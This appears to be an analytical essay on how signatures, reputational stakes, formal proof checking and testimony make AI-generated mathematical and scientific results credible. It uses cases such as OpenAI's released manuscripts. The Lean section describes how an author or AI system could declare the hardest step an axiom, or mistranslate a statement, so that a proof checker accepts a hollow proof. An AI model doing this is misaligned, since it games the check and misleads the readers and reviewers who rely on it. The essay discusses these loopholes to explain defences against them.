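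Fourie finds something similar for journals that screen papers automatically. If authors can run the same screening tool, they can fix the flaws it flags without improving the paper's contribution. When some authors do this and others don't, the value of the journal's approval depends on how hard it is to pass the screen, not on what the screen can detect.

AI does not reduce the reputation an author stakes on a paper, since an author who spent an afternoon on it can lose as much standing as one who spent a year. The researchers in Achim's model know their own quality but can no longer prove it through the effort their work requires. An endorser who cannot detect errors has a different problem, because their reputation is still at stake but they don't know whether the claim is sound. Achim's remedy, a submission fee that rises with scope, works because AI does not reduce the fee, and a reputational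 stake has the same advantage.

Easier production of papers harms the signature in a less direct way. Someone who had spent several months working out a proof normally understood it, so readers could mostly assume that the signer was competent to check it. *greCAPTCHA* (2026) argues that AI use opens a gap between authors and their manuscripts, so the text can no longer serve as evidence of authorship. In the model's terms, readers can no longer infer a fairly high detection rate from the existence of the paper.

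There is also less reason to acquire that competence if nobody checks. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models a researcher who divides effort between making a paper true and making it look good. Looking good helps the researcher only when reviewers don't verify the paper. As the number of claims outgrows the capacity to check them, the return on appearances rises. Once it exceeds the return on even the first hour of real work, the researcher puts all their effort into appearances. This threshold does not depend on how reliable a journal's decisions have been, so a good record doesn't show that the journal is far from it. Overwhelmed readers may also stop checking established authors altogether, as they do in *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026).

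### Responsibility as a formula

Mathematicians who object to AI-generated papers have noticed that the statements accompanying these papers sound alike. In *Where I Stand on AI*, Lazić (2026) complains about papers posted under the motto "AI generated, human verified". Lazić writes that the human author is often not an expert in the methods the draft uses, and guards against mistakes by having another AI system translate the proof into a formal language. The paper then comes with stock phrases such as "the correctness of the paper is the sole responsibility of the authors".

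Lazić imagines a professor who gives a problem to a doctoral student, tidies up the student's solution, and posts it as sole author. The professor thanks the student, describes the paper as "student generated, professor verified", and accepts sole responsibility for its correctness. Lazić asks what the difference is. The comparison is mainly about credit, and nobody would think that accepting responsibility excuses the professor. But it also shows that a statement of responsibility tells a reader little about the proof, since the professor could write it without having understood any of the proof.

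Papers about these problems use similar wording. Fourie used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to help with derivations, and accepts responsibility for all errors. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) states that its author "remains fully responsible for the submitted manuscript". Galdin and Silbert use the older version, "All errors are our own", which appeared in economists' acknowledgements long before language models existed.

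If everyone writes the sentence, readers cannot use it to tell who checked and who didn't. It probably changes the stake very little as well, because authors whose theorem fails will lose standing whether or not they wrote it. Statements about what somebody did are more useful because they can be false, and a reader might one day find out. For example, Fourie also reports having reviewed every claim, and *When disclosure rules are not enough* reports that its author verified the facts and citations.

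Lazić also predicts that mathematicians who sign even partly AI-produced papers will permanently lose their reputation among colleagues who avoid AI. Signers would then have a large stake, but the penalty would be the same whether a paper was right or wrong. It might discourage people from signing, but it would give them no reason to find out which papers are wrong.

### How much the reader can lose

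Someone who accepts this argument can still reply that the signal's failure may not matter much, because the signature becomes uninformative just as readers stop needing it. A signature can raise a reader's confidence from p to at most 1, so it can add at most 1−p. When the source is right 80 per cent of the time, a signature can add up to 20 percentage points, and the good checker's signature in the worked example adds about 18. When an AI system is right 99 per cent of the time, even a perfect signature adds only one point.

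The reply is sound for a reader who wants to know about one claim and has a good idea of p. It is weaker for science as a whole, because results build on each other. Suppose a theorem relies on fifty earlier ones, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all fifty are right is only about 60 per cent. If endorsers who catch nine errors in ten had checked and endorsed them all, the chance for each would rise by less than one percentage point, to about 99.9 per cent, but the chance for all fifty would rise by about 35 points, to about 95 per cent.

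It is also hardest to motivate people to look for errors when errors are rare. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, explains that organisations may have to pay more to motivate human overseers as their AI systems become more reliable. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, workers receive an AI system's answers and decide how much effort to put into correcting them. If pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answers, the pay needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit as the AI system's error rate approaches zero. Under the simplest schemes, it grows at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate. The small model shows the same pattern. For an endorser who catches nine errors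 in ten, the smallest stake that makes checking worthwhile rises from about 9 to about 114 as p goes from 0.8 to 0.99.

Yin and colleagues propose that an employer secretly corrupt a small share of an AI system's answers and pay a bonus to workers who correct them. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, so it stays the same as the AI system improves. A journal could do something similar by altering a step in a proof before sending it to a checker. However, Yin and colleagues assume that a worker who tries hard enough will find every error. A mathematician who cannot follow the argument would miss many of the planted errors too, though the journal would at least know how many they missed.

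## The argument that endorsers can still vouch for the source

Someone who cannot check a piece of AI-generated work may still be able to vouch for the system that produced it. For example, a mathematician who cannot follow a particular proof may have used the system that wrote it for a year and found that nearly everything it produced held up. By signing, the mathematician vouches for the system rather than for the proof. Readers have some reason to believe this endorsement, because the mathematician would lose standing by signing for a system that is often wrong.

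This position accepts that the endorser cannot find errors in the claim, but denies that this makes the signature empty.

### A threshold for sources

In the small model, this endorser has a detection rate of zero. Checking would cost effort and find nothing, so the only choice is between signing blind and not signing. Signing blind pays when

p > 1 − B/(qL)

With the values used so far (B = 1, q = 0.3, L = 10), the threshold is two-thirds. Endorsers apply it to each claim if they can judge claims individually, and otherwise have to apply it to the source.

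Suppose half of all AI systems are right 60 per cent of the time and half 90 per cent, and only endorsers know which are which. A reader who sees an unsigned claim and knows nothing else should give it a 75 per cent chance of being right. Signing a claim is worth −0.2 to the endorser if it comes from a weaker system and 0.7 if it comes from a better one, so endorsers sign only for the better half. The signature therefore raises the reader's estimate from 75 to 90 per cent, even though nobody has checked the claim.

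In this example, endorsers sign 60 per cent of right claims and 20 per cent of wrong ones. This ratio of 3 is the same as the selective endorser's in the first worked example, so an endorser's knowledge of the source can be as useful to a reader as a moderately good check of every claim.

The size of the stake, L, matters here. If L is below about 8, endorsers gain by signing for the weaker systems too, and if it is above about 33, they will not sign even for the better ones. Between those values, the stake separates good sources from bad because endorsers have private knowledge about the sources. They had none about the claims, so the stake could not separate right claims from wrong ones.

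A signature that only vouches for the source has limits that a real check does not. If a second person who knows the same system also signs, the reader's confidence stays at 90 per cent. Two endorsers who checked the claim, each independently catching nine errors in ten, would raise that confidence from 80 per cent to 98 and then to 99.8. Vouching for the source also supports every claim from it equally. In the example, ten of 100 signed claims are wrong, and someone who wants to spend two years building on one of them cannot tell from the signatures whether it is wrong.

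### What the endorser has to know

The argument works only if the endorser knows more about the source than the reader does. If somebody published trustworthy error rates for every system, readers could look up the 60 or 90 per cent themselves, and the signature would add nothing. It also adds nothing when a system is so new that endorsers know no more than anyone else. They share the readers' estimate of 75 per cent, which is above the threshold, so they sign for both good and bad systems.

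Even a fairly short record can help. In the example, if an endorser knows whether five of a system's earlier claims were right, it is worth signing a new claim when at least four were. Endorsers who follow this rule will sign for 92 per cent of the better systems and 34 per cent of the weaker ones, and a reader should give a signed claim an 82 per cent chance of being right. With twenty earlier claims instead of five, that chance rises to 87 per cent.

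But somebody must have found out whether those earlier claims were right, and it cannot have been an endorser with a detection rate of zero. Perhaps a specialist read them, a proof checker verified them, or the answers were already in a textbook. Vouching for a source therefore still depends on checks that other people made of other claims.

Those other claims may be a poor guide, because problems with known answers tend to be easier than open ones, and a system's claims can become much less reliable on harder problems even if it makes no more errors. Imagine a system that writes a convincing but wrong proof for 10 of every 1,000 problems, whatever their difficulty. On fairly easy problems, it also finds 500 correct proofs and reports no proof for the rest, so 98 per cent of its claims are right. On famous open problems it finds only 10 correct proofs per 1,000, so half of its claims are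 wrong.

An endorser who relied on the record from the easier problems would expect to gain 0.94 by signing a proof of a famous conjecture, but would lose 0.5 on average. Readers would be 98 per cent confident in claims that are as likely to be wrong as right. This could happen even if the endorser is sincere, has a lot to lose, and has an excellent record.

Errors must also surface often enough to deter endorsers. If fewer than a quarter of them did, endorsers in the example would sign for the weaker systems too. Endorsers would also have reason to do so if they could sign in bulk and were penalised only for the first exposed error. An endorser would then lose 0.2 on average by signing one claim from a 60 per cent system, but gain about 0.3 by signing five at once. Bulk signing is a particular concern when people vouch for sources, because anyone who trusts a system enough to sign one of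 its claims has just as much reason to sign all the others.

### Warranties and certificates

Economists have studied how someone who knows a product's quality can convince buyers who don't. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered a single seller with no repeat customers and every reason to mislead buyers.

In one version, the seller can make statements that anyone can verify after the sale, such as how many apples are in a box. A seller with seven apples would rather say "at least seven" than "at least six", because buyers will pay more. Buyers who hear "at least six" should therefore conclude that there are exactly six, and buyers who hear nothing should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller might as well tell the whole truth.

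By the same reasoning, if a company has measured how often its AI system is wrong and doesn't publish the figure, readers should suspect that the figure is bad. But this holds only if readers know the company has the figure and outsiders can easily confirm it once it is published. Confirming it is harder when outsiders are not allowed to use the system.

In Grossman's other version, a product's quality is hard to describe or verify, but its failures are easy to see, so the seller can offer a warranty. Grossman shows that buyers who dislike risk should expect a full warranty, one that leaves them equally well off whether or not the product fails, because a seller would offer less only to gain at their expense. Sellers of good and bad products therefore all offer full warranties. Buyers can't infer quality from the warranty, but they don't need to, because they are insured. Grossman contrasts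 this with a model by Spence in which better firms offer more generous warranties and buyers can tell them apart.

Like a warranty, a scientific endorsement works only if the endorser knows something about the quality of the source and failures become visible later. But it provides no insurance, because a reputational stake doesn't compensate people who relied on a false theorem. Readers need signatures to separate good sources from bad ones, as warranties do in Spence's model. If every source came with the same signature, as every product comes with the same warranty in Grossman's model, readers would bear the risk and learn nothing about the quality of the source.

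An endorser who did not produce the claim is more like a certifier, a third party that learns a product's quality and tells buyers something about it. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn.

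*Coarse Grades* describes two labels used on household appliances in the United States. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its exact consumption and expected cost.

Like the Energy Star, a signature shows only that a threshold was met. Readers can infer that the source is probably right more than two-thirds of the time, but not whether the figure is 70 per cent or 99. Lizzeri's monopoly certifier could publish an exact grade but prefers not to, whereas an endorser can only sign or decline, and the stake determines how reliable a source must be before the endorser signs. Endorsers with different stakes could give readers a finer scale, provided that readers knew what each endorser had to lose. Someone who would lose 100 instead of 10 should sign only for sources that are right more than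 about 97 per cent of the time, so that person's signature would mean more.

Lizzeri's result is also a reason to be wary when only one certifier knows how good a source is. That certifier may prefer to tell readers very little, even when it could tell them everything. AI companies are in this position with systems they have not released.

### OpenAI's ten results

The best-known case of a company vouching for its own system is OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026. According to the company, the results concern problems whose main question had gone at least a decade without progress. An internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, found the arguments. People at the company used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated each argument into Lean.

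The staff declined authorship because they said it would misrepresent how the proofs came about, and they took responsibility only for correctness. They do not say that anyone at OpenAI had followed every proof. But they were not relying on the system's record alone, since a proof checker could verify the Lean versions. So they are mainly vouching that the formal theorems match the ones in the manuscripts.

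OpenAI probably knows far more than its readers about how reliable the system is, because it has seen the failures as well as the successes. Willison (2026) noticed that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. Readers could not judge the system's reliability from that number alone, because a system that reports that it found no solution has not made a false claim. They would also need to know how many of the failures had looked like proofs.

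They cannot find out by experiment either. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, a set of recommendations from September 2026 that drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. Its main concern is human understanding, but the practice also means that outsiders must take the company's word for how often the model is right. The August statement mentions one earlier success, a disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, and lists five papers that followed from this work. That record is short, but it is on open problems, which other mathematicians have had reason to examine.

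Some differences between a company's stake and a scientist's favour the company. A company that doubts a system can improve it, while a scientist can only refuse to sign for it. The company's stake therefore gives it an incentive to raise p, which the small model treats as fixed. A company also has no retirement date, so it may have more future business to lose than a scientist five years from retirement.

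But the benefit of signing is larger too. The threshold depends on the ratio of B to qL, so if a company gains a thousand times as much as a scientist from a correct-looking result and loses a thousand times as much from an exposed error, it will vouch for the same sources. The Next Web points out, in the case of Google, that AI companies use mathematical ability as evidence of general intelligence, which gives them a commercial reason to announce results before mathematicians can evaluate them. The loss may also be smaller than it looks. Most of OpenAI's customers don't buy its products to prove theorems, so a retraction that would end a mathematician's career might cost the company few sales.

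OpenAI also promised less than an author does, because its statement covers only correctness, while ACM's authors answer for everything in a paper, including how it treats earlier work. After complaints about the August results, OpenAI told Scientific American (2026) that it would make "small updates" to a paper, in line with standard academic practice. Fournier-Facio, one of the critics, told the magazine that a company fully participating in high-level research should meet the same academic standards as everyone else.

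Those standards require some things that no payment or apology can replace. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* describes a norm that authors understand their argument and have verified it themselves, and notes that people who make major advances usually travel to other universities to give talks and answer questions. Someone who vouches only for the source can say little in these talks beyond how well the system has done before.

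It is also less clear who would bear the loss. ACM does not permit collective authorship, so the mathematician Michael Harris, who writes Silicon Reckoner, concludes that OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish any of the ten results in an ACM journal. Unlike a named author, an employee covered by the word "we" may be able to leave a damaged reputation behind when changing jobs.

Harris mainly objects that the statement contradicts the principle of human authorship, which both ACM's rules and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* uphold. Under the declaration, results belong to specific authors, who both take credit for the discovery and assume responsibility for its correctness. One of its authors complained to Harris in a private message that it was "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI to accept all the responsibility and none of the credit.

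The complaint about credit is a weaker objection to the endorsement's value than it seems. In the model, credit is part of the benefit of signing, and an endorser who gains less from signing will be pickier. If OpenAI had gained nothing, B would be zero, and the company would have had reason to sign only for a source that never made mistakes. But OpenAI did gain something, because credit for Astra promotes the company, and Harris observes that OpenAI seemed keen for its next major model to get the credit.

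A reader commenting on Harris's post argued that a company that wants credit for the good effects of its system's output should accept liability for the bad effects, but wondered whether any company would agree to that. Liability would make the statement more like Grossman's warranty, because people who relied on a false result would get some compensation. OpenAI was more guarded in October, when it posted 722 manuscripts and warned that results without a formal version might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

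### Staking reputation by formula

Readers can only guess what OpenAI or a professor would lose by being wrong. Two proposals from 2026 would quantify that loss.

*Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) describes a platform on which AI agents would publish papers and review each other's work under permanent identities. An agent vouches for a paper by staking some of its reputation, in an amount it chooses. It loses reputation in proportion to the stake if the paper is later retracted, and gains reputation in proportion to the stake if the paper's replication score rises above a set level. The score is the share of replication attempts that succeeded, with closer replications counting for more. Dogah has implemented parts of the platform in a prototype, but the staking is only a proposal, and there are no results yet.

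In the small model, signing brings a fixed benefit and a larger stake makes the endorser choosier. In Traxia, a larger stake multiplies the bonus and the penalty alike, so it does not change which papers are worth staking on. That depends on how large the bonus is relative to the penalty, and on how often right claims pass replication compared with how often editors retract wrong ones. Dogah does not specify the relative size of the bonus and penalty, and nobody knows how the replication and retraction rates compare.

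Suppose that the bonus and the penalty are equal, that no wrong claim passes replication, and that editors never retract a right one. If the share of right claims that pass replication equals the share of wrong claims that editors retract, staking raises an agent's reputation on average when the source is right more than half the time. If the first share is twice the second, the source only has to be right more than a third of the time, so an agent could build a good reputation by vouching for a system that is usually wrong.

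Traxia also includes a stake on the source itself. When an agent runs on a proprietary model, a named person must sign the record of how the agent was developed, and loses reputation if the record turns out to be false or materially incomplete. This would help readers find out what kind of agent they are relying on, but the signer vouches for the agent's history, not for how often it is right. Dogah acknowledges that the signer might collude with the agent's owner to invent the record, and that the design relies on a neutral platform operator.

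In Traxia, whoever decides on retractions also decides which endorsers lose their stakes. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, sees this kind of problem as the central difficulty of any such system, since someone has to judge the judgements and the truth about a scientific claim may stay unknown for years. Prost's own design, MagMell, is a network on which anyone could publish and readers would stake reputation for or against a paper. Nobody has built it, but Prost has simulated parts of it.

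MagMell would settle a stake in four steps:

- A reader stakes up to a tenth of their available reputation on the paper doing better, or worse, than expected.
- The system records a forecast for the paper, on a scale from −1 to 1, based on its authors' records and what is normal in their field.
- The system holds the stake for up to a year or two while other researchers read, cite and perhaps replicate the paper.
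- It then works out how the paper did among readers with no links to the person who staked, and compares this with the forecast.

Suppose a reader stakes 10 units in favour of a paper with a forecast of 0.2. Leaving aside a small bonus for informative reports, the reader gets back 11.2 units if the outcome is 0.6 and 8.8 if it is −0.2. A reader who stakes 10 units against the paper gets back only 8.2 if the outcome is 0.6, because Prost penalises unfounded criticism more heavily than unfounded praise.

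The forecast already accounts for the authors' public record, so a reader gains nothing on average by endorsing a paper just because its authors are known to be reliable. Only a reader who knows more than the record shows can expect to gain. MagMell therefore rewards only the private knowledge that makes vouching for a source informative.

However, the outcome mostly measures whether other researchers cited or used the paper, not whether it was right. In the simulation, counting these uses gave people who endorsed papers at random a small profit, while honest endorsers earned nothing. An endorsement brought a paper more readers and therefore more citations, which then confirmed the endorsement. Prost corrected this by comparing the citations with the number expected from the paper's readership. Honest endorsers then gained 1.3 per cent of their stake on average, and random ones lost as much.

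Prost found no good remedy for the other problem, which is that wrong papers are rarely shown to be wrong. In every version of the simulation, between 81 and 98 per cent of honest criticisms were never settled, and the critics got their stakes back. This happened because few people read poor papers in the first place, not because criticism made the papers less visible. By the time of settlement, a criticised paper had had 1.4 independent readers on average, compared with 79 for an endorsed one. The share of unsettled criticisms hardly changed when Prost stopped criticism from affecting a paper's visibility.

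Making everyone spend 15 per cent of their reading on criticised papers brought the unsettled share down to 81 per cent. But it took attention away from other papers, and the correlation between authors' ranks and the true quality of their work fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Prost suggests instead that a large enough stake on a criticism could trigger a review by a panel, drawn at random from qualified members with no links to either side. Prost has not tested this. The panel would also need members who can find the error, and they may be hard to recruit if the paper is an AI-generated proof that its endorser could not follow.

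## Two rival accounts: independent checking and personal assurance

A proof checker could do this panel's job for some papers. It can go through a proof of any length, and everyone who runs it gets the same verdict. Readers who can rely on this independent checking may not need to know who signed the proof or what the signer stands to lose. Some philosophers of testimony set the stake aside for a different reason. They think people who sign are giving readers their word rather than evidence, and readers who accept it are trusting a person.

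### Theorems without authors

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, took part in the workshop behind the Leiden Declaration but did not sign it. One of the passages he doubts reserves credit and responsibility for humans. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he imagines a future AI system that reads the literature, solves many of the problems it finds there, and has its solutions *autoformalised*, or translated by software into a language such as Lean. Nobody would then seriously doubt that the solutions were correct, he writes, and "there would be nothing for a human to take credit for or responsibility for".

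In the small model, this kind of formalisation raises p close to 1 before anyone signs, so a signature adds almost nothing, however much the signer has at stake.

Some results need no endorsement, even without a formal proof. In July 2026, a counterexample found by AI refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. The counterexample is a few lines long, and *Mathematics and AI* (2026) points out that anyone can easily check it. A reader who has done the calculation learns nothing more about the counterexample's correctness from someone's endorsement.

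Readers might still want an author who can explain the proof. Gowers supposes that a language model could do this too, in whatever detail the reader likes. He suggests that if theorems stopped being associated with mathematicians, it might matter no more than most stars having no name. He worries much more that people will stop spending the years it takes to become experts, leaving a vast literature that no community understands. To prevent this, he would give most of the credit for an AI solution to whoever digests it and explains it to others, even if somebody else prompted the system.

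Part of the thought experiment had come true by the time Gowers wrote it. Formalising a proof could once take months or years, according to Scientific American, but he had just used an AI system called Aristotle to formalise a complicated paper without knowing any Lean.

Michael Harris answered Gowers in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, which reports that Thomas Hales, another prominent mathematician, shares Gowers's doubts. Harris thinks that who counts as an author is a political decision that reasoning will not settle. He also points out that when courts spent decades on who was responsible for the gas leak at Bhopal, nobody proposed holding the tank responsible.

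The tank example illustrates that people want a person to answer for harm. But Gowers describes a case with no error to answer for, so the comparison counts against his view only if formalised proofs can still be wrong, which depends on what a proof checker leaves unchecked.

### What the computer checks

Emily Riehl, whose rule for AI-generated proofs prompted Capucci's remark about reputation, approached the subject as a journal editor handling papers that tend to be long, technical and hard to referee. In her 2025 slides, *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, she warns that a lot of AI-generated mathematics is pretty good and "all of it looks good", but a single small error can make a false conclusion appear proven.

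According to a summary in the thread that Blanchard started, her rule requires a text in ordinary language to accompany the formal proof, and human referees to vet both. Riehl was blunter on the radio in 2026, in Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?*. She said that if an AI system produces a proof that is beyond human understanding and exists only in prose, there is an argument for throwing it in the garbage and asking for a formal one.

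Part of her case is that people check less than they seem to. In 1998 Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then started a project to formalise it, which took another eleven years.

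Riehl also quotes Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who found mistakes in his own published and well-studied papers. Voevodsky observed that a trusted author's technical argument "is hardly ever checked in detail" when it resembles arguments known to be correct. This is a problem for anyone who relies on an author's reputational stake. A trusted author has the most to lose from an exposed error, but if readers check that author's work less, the exposure rate q falls as the loss L rises, and the expected loss qL may not rise.

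A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. In Lean and similar systems, a statement defines a *type*, which is roughly a description of a kind of object, and a proof must construct an object of that type. A small core program, the *kernel*, checks the construction and accepts it only if every step follows one of a fixed list of logical rules. To prove "A and B", for instance, the author must supply a proof of A and a proof of B.

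Riehl illustrates this with Cantor's theorem that no function from the natural numbers to the sets of natural numbers reaches every such set. The proof assumes that some function f does reach them all. It defines D as the set of numbers k that are not in f(k), and the checker confirms that D is a set of natural numbers. By the assumption, some number d has f(d) = D. But then d is in D exactly when it is not in D, which is a contradiction. The author has to prove both directions of this equivalence, and if one is missing, the checker shows that it still has to be proved.

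The detection rate for errors in the reasoning is therefore close to 1. The remaining risk of a bug in the kernel is small, partly because people can check the same proof with a second, independently written kernel.

A proof that Lean accepts can still mislead in two ways. First, it may rely on added axioms, which are statements that Lean lets authors declare true without proof. This is useful for work in progress, but an author or an AI system could also declare the hardest step of a proof to be an axiom and then deduce the theorem from it in a few lines. An axiom that contradicts the others is worse, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

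This is easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* asks AI companies to supply a "challenge file" containing the statement to be proved, for use with a tool called comparator. Comparator tests whether the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement from permitted axioms.

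The second danger is that the formal statement does not match what its author meant. Riehl warns of this on her slides, and no tool removes the danger. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Somebody might formalise this as "there are primes p and q such that n − p − q = 0". On paper the two statements are equivalent. In Lean, however, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 10 − 11 − 2 equals 0. Any prime p larger than n therefore satisfies the equation, whatever q is, and Lean will accept a proof a few lines long that is valid but does not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

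### Who vouches for the statement

Someone who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and confirm that it means what it should. The formalisation leaderboard on Lean's website divides the work this way. Every new problem is carefully reviewed before it is accepted, and solutions are verified automatically.

The reading is harder for some theorems than for others. The Riemann hypothesis is short to state, and its definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library that thousands of other proofs use. People could therefore check the statement of Alpöge's theorem while barely reading the proof. A theorem about newly invented objects may rest on many pages of new definitions, any of which could go wrong as subtraction did in the Goldbach example. The Leiden Declaration lists such mistranslations as a threat. Gowers replies that the whole problem of plausible but wrong arguments feels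 less serious than it did a year earlier, partly because autoformalisation keeps improving.

We can use the small model to estimate how much a signature adds to a reader's confidence here. Suppose that one formal statement in fifty mistranslates the paper's claim, and count every such claim as wrong. Once Lean has accepted the proof, a reader should be 98 per cent confident in the claim. If an endorser who would catch nine in ten mistranslations also reads the statement and signs, the reader's confidence rises to 0.98/0.982, or about 99.8 per cent.

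This signature is informative again, because the endorser can detect the errors that remain. But a self-interested endorser will read the definitions only if that is quick. With the same stake as before, the gain from checking is 0.02 × 0.9 × 2, or 0.036, so the check has to take less than about an eighth of the effort it took in the original example. Reading a page of definitions might well be that much easier than working through a proof. The endorser still needs to know the field, so formalisation does little for a signer who can't tell whether the definitions are the usual ones.

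Authors also answer for more than correctness. Lean cannot check whether somebody else had the idea first or whether a theorem matters. Kevin Carlson, in Blanchard's thread, expected significance to become much harder to verify than correctness, and thought a human would have to take responsibility for a paper's argument for its own significance as fully as before. John Baez foresaw large numbers of rigorous proofs of boring results.

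Some mathematicians would keep authors responsible even for correctness. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), produced by a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October 2026, recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice. It says that unless a paper spells out who did what, its authors should together understand it "at a granular level" and take responsibility for its claims, and that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this. This seems too strong as a claim about how confident readers should be, since a formal proof with a well-checked statement is about as certain whether or not its authors understand it. It makes more sense as a claim about what authors owe their colleagues, and the report also calls for authors to be able to summarise their work clearly and answer questions about it.

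### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 comes close to an experiment on these questions, because one endorser published formalised and unformalised results together. A group of nine mathematicians called AGMAI, which includes Gowers, had advised the company beforehand. According to AGMAI, OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, and they set up an independent, unpaid group instead. A week before the release, the group recommended that companies formalise their proofs as far as possible and, where that would cause unacceptable delays, state clearly how far the formalisation had got.

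OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on this advice. OpenAI published Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised to add others as it obtained them.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in theoretical computer science and neighbouring fields, quotes the repository's introduction, which says that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The catalogue marks each group of papers that has a formal version with a "Lean" badge.

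On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. At least one of the three concerned Weil classes on abelian eightfolds, a topic connected with the Hodge conjecture, where very few people could have spotted a wrong sign.

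The three had almost certainly not been formalised. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, and if it had accepted some other proof of the same theorem, OpenAI could have corrected the manuscript instead of withdrawing it.

Three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts is about 0.4 per cent. This is a minimum, since it counts only errors found within a day, when most of the papers can't have had a careful reader. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, whereas checking one by hand could take an expert weeks. The earlier calculation about a theorem that relies on fifty others also assumed independent errors, but here one mistake led to all three withdrawals.

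On 6 October, a reader could use the label "Lean" to tell the 722 manuscripts apart, but not OpenAI's name, which was on all of them. The company presumably had the same stake in the formalised and unformalised results, and that stake did not prevent the wrong sign. This is good evidence for the checking account, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's name still deserves some credit, because the company itself gave an accurate warning about the unformalised results.

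### Where there is nothing to formalise

An experiment has no equivalent of the kernel. If researchers share their data and code, a reader can rerun the analysis to test whether the published numbers follow from the data, but not whether anyone collected the data as the paper describes. Rerunning the postdoc's analysis in Machery's account could have confirmed the results, because the postdoc invented the data but may have done the arithmetic correctly.

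Replication tests more, but it is expensive and its result is not conclusive. Suppose a replication succeeds 80 per cent of the time when a claim is right and 5 per cent of the time when it is wrong. A success then multiplies the odds that the claim is right by 16, so a reader who had given it an even chance should now give it about 94 per cent. That is a strong check, though much weaker than the one Lean provides. If the replication fails, the same reader should still give the claim about a one-in-six chance of being right.

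Readers also have to trust whoever reports a replication. Anyone can rerun a proof checker on a laptop, but hardly any reader of a clinical trial can recruit new patients. In experimental science, an independent check therefore usually reaches the reader as another signed report, from someone who may also have been careless or dishonest. Several reports from unconnected laboratories are better than one, but readers still have to rely on the people who wrote them.

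AI could also reduce the work of checking in these fields by running analyses or even experiments automatically. Readers would then have to trust whoever controlled the equipment and reported its measurements. Gowers's argument does not extend easily to these fields, because it depends on a check that readers can carry out without trusting anyone.

### Giving one's word

So far this report has treated the signature as evidence from which readers infer something, as they might infer rain from a falling barometer. The philosopher Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that this misdescribes what happens when one person tells another something.

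Moran discusses an example from Paul Grice. Someone wants Mr X to know that his wife is being unfaithful, and could either show him a photograph or draw him a picture. The photograph would be just as convincing if Mr X had found it lying on the floor. The drawing gives him a reason to believe anything only if he sees that somebody is using it to tell him something. Moran thinks assertions are like the drawing. By asserting something, a speaker openly takes responsibility for its truth, and this is what gives the listener a reason to believe it.

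Deliberateness illustrates the difference between the two accounts. If a detective learns that somebody left a footprint on purpose, the footprint loses most of its value as evidence. An assertion, by contrast, counts for more when the speaker meant it as one, and words muttered in sleep do not count as telling anyone anything.

In *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), Edward Hinchman described telling as inviting the listener to trust the speaker. A listener who reasonably accepts the invitation gains a reason to believe what the speaker says, one that a mere observer of the speaker's beliefs would lack. This would explain why people feel slighted when a friend asks them the time and then treats their answer as just one more clue to what time it is.

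Applied to science, the account distinguishes a mathematician's signed paper from the same mathematician's private notebook. Someone who reads the notebook may learn exactly what the mathematician believes, but only readers of the paper have a right to complain if what they read is wrong. Freiberg's treatment of Claude's two arguments fits this account well. He told readers which argument they could hold him to by printing it under his own name and saying that he did not claim the other was correct.

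The assurance and stake accounts also differ about particular people. In the earlier example, the scientist with only five years left had little to lose, and so had reason to sign a claim they knew to be wrong. On the stake account, that signature is worth very little to readers who know the scientist's situation. But such a scientist can still give their word on Moran's and Hinchman's account, and readers can still have good reason to accept it if the scientist is honest and knows the subject.

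### An assurance from someone who cannot tell

Jennifer Lackey objected in *Learning from Words* (2008) that an assurance by itself does nothing to make a belief well founded. A speaker may sincerely invite others to trust them and take full responsibility for what they say, but still be very unreliable. A listener who accepts the invitation then has no better grounds for the belief than before.

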